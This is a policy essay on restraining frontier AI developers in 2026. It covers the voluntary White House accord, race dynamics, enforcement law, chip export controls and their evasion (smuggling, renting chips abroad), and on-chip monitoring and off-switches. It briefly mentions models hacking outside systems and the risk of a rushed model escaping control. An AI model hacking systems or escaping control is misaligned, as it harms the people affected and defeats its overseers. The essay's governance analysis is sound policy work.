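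The Communist Party's informal power over companies makes such a call credible. Many large companies have internal party committees, and state investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public. A Chinese developer facing such a decision has little hope of the kind of court suspension that Judge Lin granted Anthropic.

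China also seems to restrict some AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The following month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and China has published no such rule, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover or whether they still apply. The limits were reportedly meant to keep valuable knowledge in China, which protects the developers' capabilities rather than restraining the developers.

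Beijing has reportedly also restricted developers' access to chips, which they need for training. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The companies had wanted the chips, so this was coercion that could slow their research. The apparent motive was to help Chinese chipmakers. If Beijing came to fear a model as much as it fears dependence on Nvidia, it could similarly order a developer to stop a training run, provided that officials knew about the run.

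## Why do governments and developers settle for voluntary commitments?

The US government took two leading models offline in June 2026 with a single letter, but its main response to that summer's AI intrusions was a short list of promises with no penalties for breaking them. President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the list, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September.

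### What the six companies promised

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord, circulated a draft and was its main author, although Meta is one of the companies it is meant to restrain. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped with the wording.

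*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The companies agreed on dates for them at a meeting with officials on 3 December.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intends) during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
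| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first commitment covers training, so it applies to unreleased models, which American law barely regulates. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no regulatory duty to share them with anyone else.

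Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The administration's AI task force came closest to a threat in October, when it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December deadlines are also voluntary.

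Each company chooses and, as far as is known, pays its own auditor. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for the companies to "hire an external auditor". Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then certify them. This criticism holds even though Desai's own company sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications.

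Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people compare it with. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomes it as self-regulation, though with open questions. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

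### Why officials ask instead of ordering

Trump usually cites China as his reason for avoiding regulation. In May he said of a planned order on AI testing that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. An official who believes regulation threatens the lead will see any delay to an American model as help for China.

The government is also a customer of AI developers, so punishing a supplier hurts the government too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). When Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Claude, he gave the Pentagon six months to replace it.

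Officials depend on the developers' expertise too. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters after the accord. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that an early plan for the spring's executive order would have put technology executives and officials in a working group to design the oversight process. The government is partly responsible for this dependence because it spends so little on CAISI.

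Economic growth is another reason to settle for voluntary commitments. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the administration saw AI as an engine for the growth Trump had promised, but that voters were worried about jobs and electricity bills, and Republicans were divided over whose side to take. A voluntary accord suits a president in that position because it gives worried voters some evidence of action and places little burden on the companies.

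### The order that Trump pulled in May

The clearest evidence of lobbying concerns an executive order that would have set up a voluntary scheme. Officials began drafting it after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual hacking abilities. The draft would have let developers share a new model with the government for up to 90 days before releasing it, and it ruled out any mandatory licence. The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

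Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly warned that voluntary review could become a licensing system and slow American companies down. Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to call off the order and had found allies on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

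The claim that they changed Trump's mind rests on unnamed sources. One of Axios's sources stressed instead that Trump "just hates regulation". Both explanations may be true, because lobbying works best on someone who already partly agrees. The industry was also divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary testing.

On 2 June, Trump signed a version that Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) describes as watered down, with a period of up to 30 days instead of 90. Companies were free to ignore the process, but Trump still would not sign it until the period was shortened.

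Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach. Seventeen days after they published, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the directive that took its models offline, even though the voluntary order was already in force.

### What developers get from signing

Companies that make voluntary commitments hope to avoid harsher measures. People at the leading developers told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House partly to head off "more draconian steps". That fear was reasonable after the June directive, and it probably also influenced OpenAI when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. A promise companies draft themselves is also much more predictable than a secret letter sent on a Friday evening.

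Government goodwill matters most to a company that has lost it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord while the Pentagon's supply-chain designation still kept Claude out of military systems. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Refusing would have made Anthropic the only leading American developer to reject a safety agreement, an odd position for a company whose chief executive favours slowing development.

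Developers also want protection from state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that companies should be exempt from state rules on frontier models in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. That summer its president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord, helped fund a political group that favours one national policy over separate state laws. The group had more than $100 million to spend. Trump signed an order against conflicting state laws in December 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the accord isn't intended to.

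By May 2026, OpenAI was promoting state regulation with the White House's approval, according to Semafor. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California for a stronger law. The company seems to want rules it can predict and help write, rather than no rules at all.

The remaining incentive is fear of falling behind. Frazier and Rozenshtein support pre-release testing but concede that a company that joins a 90-day review ships later than one that doesn't. A voluntary scheme therefore puts the most cautious company at the greatest disadvantage.

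### The race as a two-player game

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. Holding back means finishing their safety work before training a stronger model. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative size matter.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
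| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to a mutual race (1 each). But A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. The mutual race is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. This game is a prisoner's dilemma.

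Promises don't change this, because A would still gain by breaking its word. But if racing brings an expected penalty of more than 1, A does better by holding back, no matter what B does. This is the deterrence condition again, with a gain of 1.

A developer might value racing alone less if it thinks that a rushed model could escape its control, or that rivals would soon catch up. If both developers value racing alone at 2 instead of 4, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, because neither side gains by defecting. The mutual race remains an equilibrium too, and which one occurs depends on trust. If A believes that B will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. A does better by holding back if q is above one half.

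In this second game, known as a stag hunt, a voluntary agreement could work without any penalty if it raised each side's confidence in the other enough. An audit of B that raised q from 0.4 to 0.6 would change A's decision, but only if A saw the results, and under the accord they go to B's board.

Trust is harder when more developers are involved. If a developer gives each of five rivals an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five will is only 59%. With seven rivals it is 48%, which is below the threshold if a single defector is enough to start the race. So it matters that Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the accord.

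Developers can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose the two developers play once for every generation of models, and either one races permanently after it catches the other cheating. With the payoffs in the table, restraint lasts if each developer values the next round at least one-third as much as the present one. If cheating stays hidden for two rounds, that threshold rises to about 58%. Better monitoring therefore helps even when nobody can impose a fine. Repetition is less effective when a developer expects the next model to decide the race, because it then puts little value on later rounds.

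Observers can't easily tell which of the two games the companies are in, because in both, a developer will race if it expects its rivals to. Trump's remark about China fits either game.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models beyond certain levels of ability unless it already had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that such a promise made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It now promises to delay development only if it believes it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

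A player that expects its rivals to race reasons this way. After the decision, a rival that had counted on Anthropic to stop at some point has less reason to stop itself, which makes Anthropic's prediction slightly more likely to come true.

On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Anthropic's argument is strongest for a long pause, during which competitors could overtake it, and weaker for a short one. OpenAI, for example, remained among the leaders after its two-week pause in the summer.

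### How companies kept earlier pledges

Before the 2026 accord, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House in July 2023, covering matters such as outside testing and the security of model weights. Nine more companies joined later. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security that they didn't describe, so the scores are better evidence of how little outsiders could check than of how many promises the companies broke.

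At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by the end of 2025. xAI had only a draft at the deadline, then missed its own date for a final version by about three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise.

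Developers seem less likely to keep promises that require them to give up computing power. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it dissolved the team responsible, and former insiders told *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to that share.

Voluntary commitments have had some effect. Many companies published frameworks, which few had before 2024, and California then made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Companies have mostly kept promises to publish documents, but their record is much poorer on promises that would slow their work, which matter most in a race.

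The signatories of the new accord mainly agreed to hire staff and auditors and hold meetings, so they will probably meet most of its deadlines. It is less certain that executives will listen to the people they hire. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

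### When the law can hold a company to its word

A voluntary promise can acquire legal force in several ways, even if the government never passes an AI law.

A government agency can write a developer's promise into a procurement contract. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid may owe three times the government's loss. In 2025, the defence company Raytheon and a firm that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements. A July 2025 order already bars agencies from buying models with "ideological biases", and the government could also require a satisfactory audit. But a developer can give up the contract, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

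Under securities law, investors can sue over materially false statements, and for a registration statement such as Anthropic's they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Statements outside such filings can also lead to legal action. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue the software company SolarWinds over security claims on its website, although the agency dropped the case in 2025. Investors must usually show that they lost money, so suing works poorly when breaking a promise made the company richer.

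**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. A first offence often leads only to an order, with fines if the company later violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it, a gap long enough for several generations of AI models. The FTC must also show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is harder for a pledge about models they can't use. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force. An FTC case against a signatory would therefore need the support of an official who also oversees the accord.

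An insurer can make cover depend on particular safeguards and withdraw it if the company lied about them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy because the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. This can work for frontier AI only if insurers are willing to cover its developers. Several large insurers asked American regulators in 2025 for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and Anthropic doubts that the industry could cover a catastrophe.

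The accord may also help people who sue after an accident. If an auditor had warned a company about a fault and the board had ignored it, the audit report would be strong evidence of negligence. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

Whether courts will hold a company to a safety promise depends on how specific the promise is. Courts often dismiss general assurances about safety as advertising, whereas a claim to have tested every model before internal use is either true or false. The companies will write the roadmaps due on 31 December and the internal standards due a month later, and their lawyers have good reason to keep both vague.

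## Can control over chips and data centres restrain developers?

Many proposals for controlling AI start with compute because developers need a huge number of chips to train a frontier model, whereas they can keep a vague promise without changing much. Somebody also has to manufacture, ship, house and power every chip, while people can easily copy code and research ideas.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is an appealing target for regulation. Outsiders can detect it, because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can deny it to someone by restricting sales. Compute can also be counted in units that roughly track what a model can do. Data and algorithms are much harder to see, withhold or count. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a rule for a handful of manufacturers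 affects everyone who buys from them.

### The size of a training run

A short formula gives the number of chips that a training run needs:

chips = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets only a share of their peak speed in practice. This share is called utilisation. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^27 operations in 90 days, on chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation. Each chip performs about 6.2 × 10^21 operations in that time, so the developer needs about 161,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 225 megawatts.

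These inputs are illustrative but realistic. The chip speed is about that of an Nvidia H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, is estimated to have taken around 5 × 10^26 operations, half as many as this run. The power figure is probably too high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the run would need about 110 megawatts. The run uses about 1% of that world stock, and satellites could easily find the building at either power level.

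Better algorithms reduce these numbers. If developers triple their efficiency every year, the same capability needs about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts two years later. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, which is close to tripling efficiency each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so developers could need from about 6,000 to 49,000 chips after two years.

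### Reporting thresholds and customer checks

Governments use the number of operations to decide which developers a rule covers. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and the three American state laws apply above 10^26. President Biden's revoked order also covered data centres with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networks. The table shows how soon a model as capable as the one in the example would fall below each threshold if efficiency tripled every year.

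| Line | Illustrative chips needed to reach it | Time until the same capability falls below it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden order, 10^20 operations per second | 50,000 | 1.1 years |
| State laws, 10^26 operations | 16,000 for 90 days | 2.1 years |
| Visible to satellites, about 10 megawatts | 7,000 | 2.8 years |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 operations | 1,600 for 90 days | 4.2 years |

This erosion matters less for the leading developers than for those behind them. Training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, the largest training run in two years will use 16 times as much compute as today's, far above every threshold. A fixed threshold therefore still covers the first company to reach a dangerous capability, but does not cover a company that reaches it a few years later with less compute. Lowering the threshold would cover the later company,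 but also many universities and ordinary businesses.

Developers can also gain capability without a large training run. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its initial training. Developers can also distil a large model into a smaller one, or let a finished model use more compute on each answer, compute that training thresholds don't count. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

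Cloud companies could check some of those figures. Their billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long. Customer checks like those banks carry out would also show who owns the customer and what it wants the chips for. A cloud company could set a warning for when a customer's usage reaches, say, half the reporting threshold, without looking at anybody's code. It could also suspend the customer's account, as cloud companies already do for other reasons.

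Such checks would cover developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Meta would have to report on themselves. A customer that splits its work among several providers is also hard to spot unless the providers share information.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes export controls the best-tested form of control over compute. The main estimates of smuggling are very uncertain:

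| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and journalists, went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. It discounts that figure for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000. Epoch AI then averages random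 draws from the two distributions. Because both have long upper tails, the combined median is higher than the midpoint of the two estimates.

The detection rate has the most influence on the result. Epoch AI assumes that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk extended CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's model. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 online listings, whose stock figures it considered patchy and probably unreliable.

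Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also used public records to identify diverted chips, and thinks its count almost certainly understates the total.

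If the central figure is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute and could power four of the illustrative training runs at once. But many sellers deal in a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time, and a frontier run needs all its chips in one place. Smuggling has therefore helped Chinese developers less than the total suggests.

### Prosecutions and penalties

American prosecutors have brought much larger cases since late 2025. In December they announced Operation Gatekeeper, which targeted a network that had allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. They brought another case that month over a $170 million scheme.

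Chip smugglers allegedly relied mostly on ordinary trade fraud, using front companies, false paperwork and intermediaries in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes one firm accused of smuggling that was founded 20 days after the licence requirement began and failed an official check in Singapore. Even so, its alleged exports continued until July 2025, nearly three years after they began.

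A well-organised smuggler can still expect to profit. Resale prices in China can be one and a half times the manufacturer's price or more. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $150 million. If the chance of detection is 25% and punishment always follows, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to deter the sale. A front company with few assets couldn't pay that. Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people American authorities can arrest, and selling the chips inside China isn't illegal there.

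Established companies with assets and a reputation to protect have received the largest fines. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence accepted a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over unlawful exports to a blacklisted Chinese entity. None of these cases punished a Chinese AI developer for using the chips. Traders bear the risk of punishment, and the controls restrain developers by making chips scarcer and more expensive.

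### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer doesn't have to smuggle chips if it can rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing is not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A data centre abroad could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally import them.

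In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, which may have let Chinese companies buy advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026). A year later BIS (2026) issued guidance that an older rule still required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located.

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of breaking American export rules. He said the company had acquired servers containing Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably for training, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) reported in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation.

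BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

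1. The licence requirement attaches to the chips. This lets BIS restrict cloud services without abandoning its view that selling compute is not in itself an export.
2. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The illustrative chip scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips. Linked data centres count together.
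3. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.
4. Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

A developer limited to 750 of these chips would need about 53 years to finish the illustrative training run. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the operator is American-owned and its suppliers report the transactions. BIS (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

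American officials can't easily prosecute a data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, but they can threaten to withhold Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the operator will want. That threat is therefore stronger than a fine, provided that the US Bureau of Industry and Security learns who the operator's customers are.

Early signs suggest the rule matters to Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to finish its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but a source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had made distillation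 harder, so the rule isn't the only cause of the delay. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 also fell 7% between the end of October and late November, which fits a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes.

Even if these predictions are right, the rule would slow Chinese developers without stopping them. The United States has also loosened other controls. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case rather than presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and checks on remote users. The H200 computes about as fast as the illustrative chip, so the United States is willing to let Chinese companies buy chips suitable for large training runs while trying to stop them from renting more of them abroad.

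### Controls built into the chips

Export controls mostly work at the point of sale. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that report on or limit the chip's use, could keep working after it. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 ways of governing compute on a four-point scale. Only some of them require new hardware. Some get more than one rating because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

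| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or functional prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip meters, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches |
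| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

Most of the methods that are ready either monitor compute from outside or rely on paperwork, and even these have weaknesses. For example, software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to disguise their work.

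An off-switch would work like a prepaid meter. The chip holds an allowance that falls with every computation, and a regulator tops it up by sending signed digital licences. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops working. One design repeats a tiny security circuit 10,000 times across the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that circuits so small could also resist attackers who study a chip's power use or disrupt its voltage.

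Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If the companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, other countries may have learned to make advanced chips that lack these mechanisms.

No chip can resist every attack by its owner, but Ansari argues that it doesn't need to. Tampering only has to cost a company more than obeying would. A state with a specialised laboratory could open up individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive, and inspectors might find the damage. Sabotage during design or manufacture is more worrying because it could affect an entire production run.

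Foreign buyers may also refuse chips that the US government could switch off in a dispute. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reassure some of them, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Such arrangements matter most for a treaty between rivals.

### Location checks and the bills in Congress

Location verification is the closest of these ideas to deployment. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server and can't be in mainland China, which is much further away.

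The test can prove that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it's far away, because the network may be congested. Nvidia's H100 already has secure components that could respond to the test. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run the system for less than $1 million over several years, which is much cheaper than investigating smugglers. The test would probably raise the chance of detection far above 25% for chips that take part. But it wouldn't reveal who is using a chip, so the GB300s that Moonshot allegedly used in Thailand would have passed a check that they were in Thailand.

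The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export and make exporters report signs of diversion. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. Neither bill is known to have become law by early December. The remote access bill would still be useful after the November rule, because it would let BIS regulate the service directly instead of through conditions on chip sales.

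### What chip controls miss

A requirement for new chips would not cover those already in use. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia alone had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. It also reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows equally fast, chips sold before a new requirement will make up 40% of its computing power after one year and 16% after two. Old chips soon become unimportant for developing frontier models, but the 15 million H100-equivalents counted in January 2026 could still power more than 90 of the illustrative training runs at once, and better algorithms will make them more useful.

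Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace the chips that the controls block. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A game-theoretic model that Ansari cites suggests that very strict controls could backfire by speeding up Chinese innovation.

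China nevertheless has enough chips for frontier training. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of its compute, it has about 2 million in total, enough for 12 of the illustrative runs. These chips are spread among many companies, which also need them for experiments and serving customers. Chip controls can therefore keep Chinese developers behind American ones, but can't guarantee that none of them reaches a particular capability.

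Developers may also learn to train large models on chips scattered across many sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and one project synchronised its machines only every 38 minutes. If this worked for frontier models, satellites would have no single large building to detect. But Z.AI's delayed flagship has about 3 trillion parameters, 300 times as many as the largest of these models. Developers would also still have to buy chips for each site.

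Open-weight models that are already public are beyond the reach of chip controls. A 750-billion-parameter model, the size of the one Z.AI used as the base for its November release, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single server with eight H200s. A government would have to control individual servers to stop people from running such a model.

### Legal obstacles at home

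The United States has used chip controls almost entirely against foreigners. Applying them to American developers would raise different legal problems, because an export law can't stop Amazon from renting chips to another American company.

Privacy law is one obstacle. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids public cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral judge. A cloud company could make the same argument about its customer list.

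These obstacles affect how Congress would have to write a compute law more than whether it could pass one. Congress could create an exception for large training runs and let companies contest a demand before complying. Banks must already report large transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld that requirement in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

Mandatory monitoring inside the chip would probably meet more resistance. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, compare it with the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court heard the dispute, so it remained unclear how far the government can force a company to open up its own security system. Developers would also ask who would hold the data and how securely.

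Bernabei and colleagues still favour such monitoring, and reply that the chip should record very little. It might report whether a run had passed a compute threshold, or save snapshots of the model's weights, but not record the training data. The threshold report would reveal little, but the snapshots would contain the weights, which a thief would most want to steal. Sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot instead would be safer, because inspectors could use it to check a model later but nobody could reconstruct the weights from it.

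Bernabei and colleagues also expected cooperation, because the leading companies had signed voluntary commitments and OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for an international agency to verify compute. The companies' later record on such commitments makes that evidence look weaker. The paper concluded that the main constraint was political, not technological. That is fair for reporting rules and customer checks, which a government could introduce with existing technology. But the paper's more ambitious proposals would need an on-chip meter, and two years later Ansari still found no working prototype of one.

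## Could rival states check each other's compliance?

Chip controls can slow Chinese developers, but they don't show the US or Chinese government what the other's developers do with the chips they already own. A limit on both countries, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, would need an agreement. Each government would comply only if it could tell that the other was complying too.

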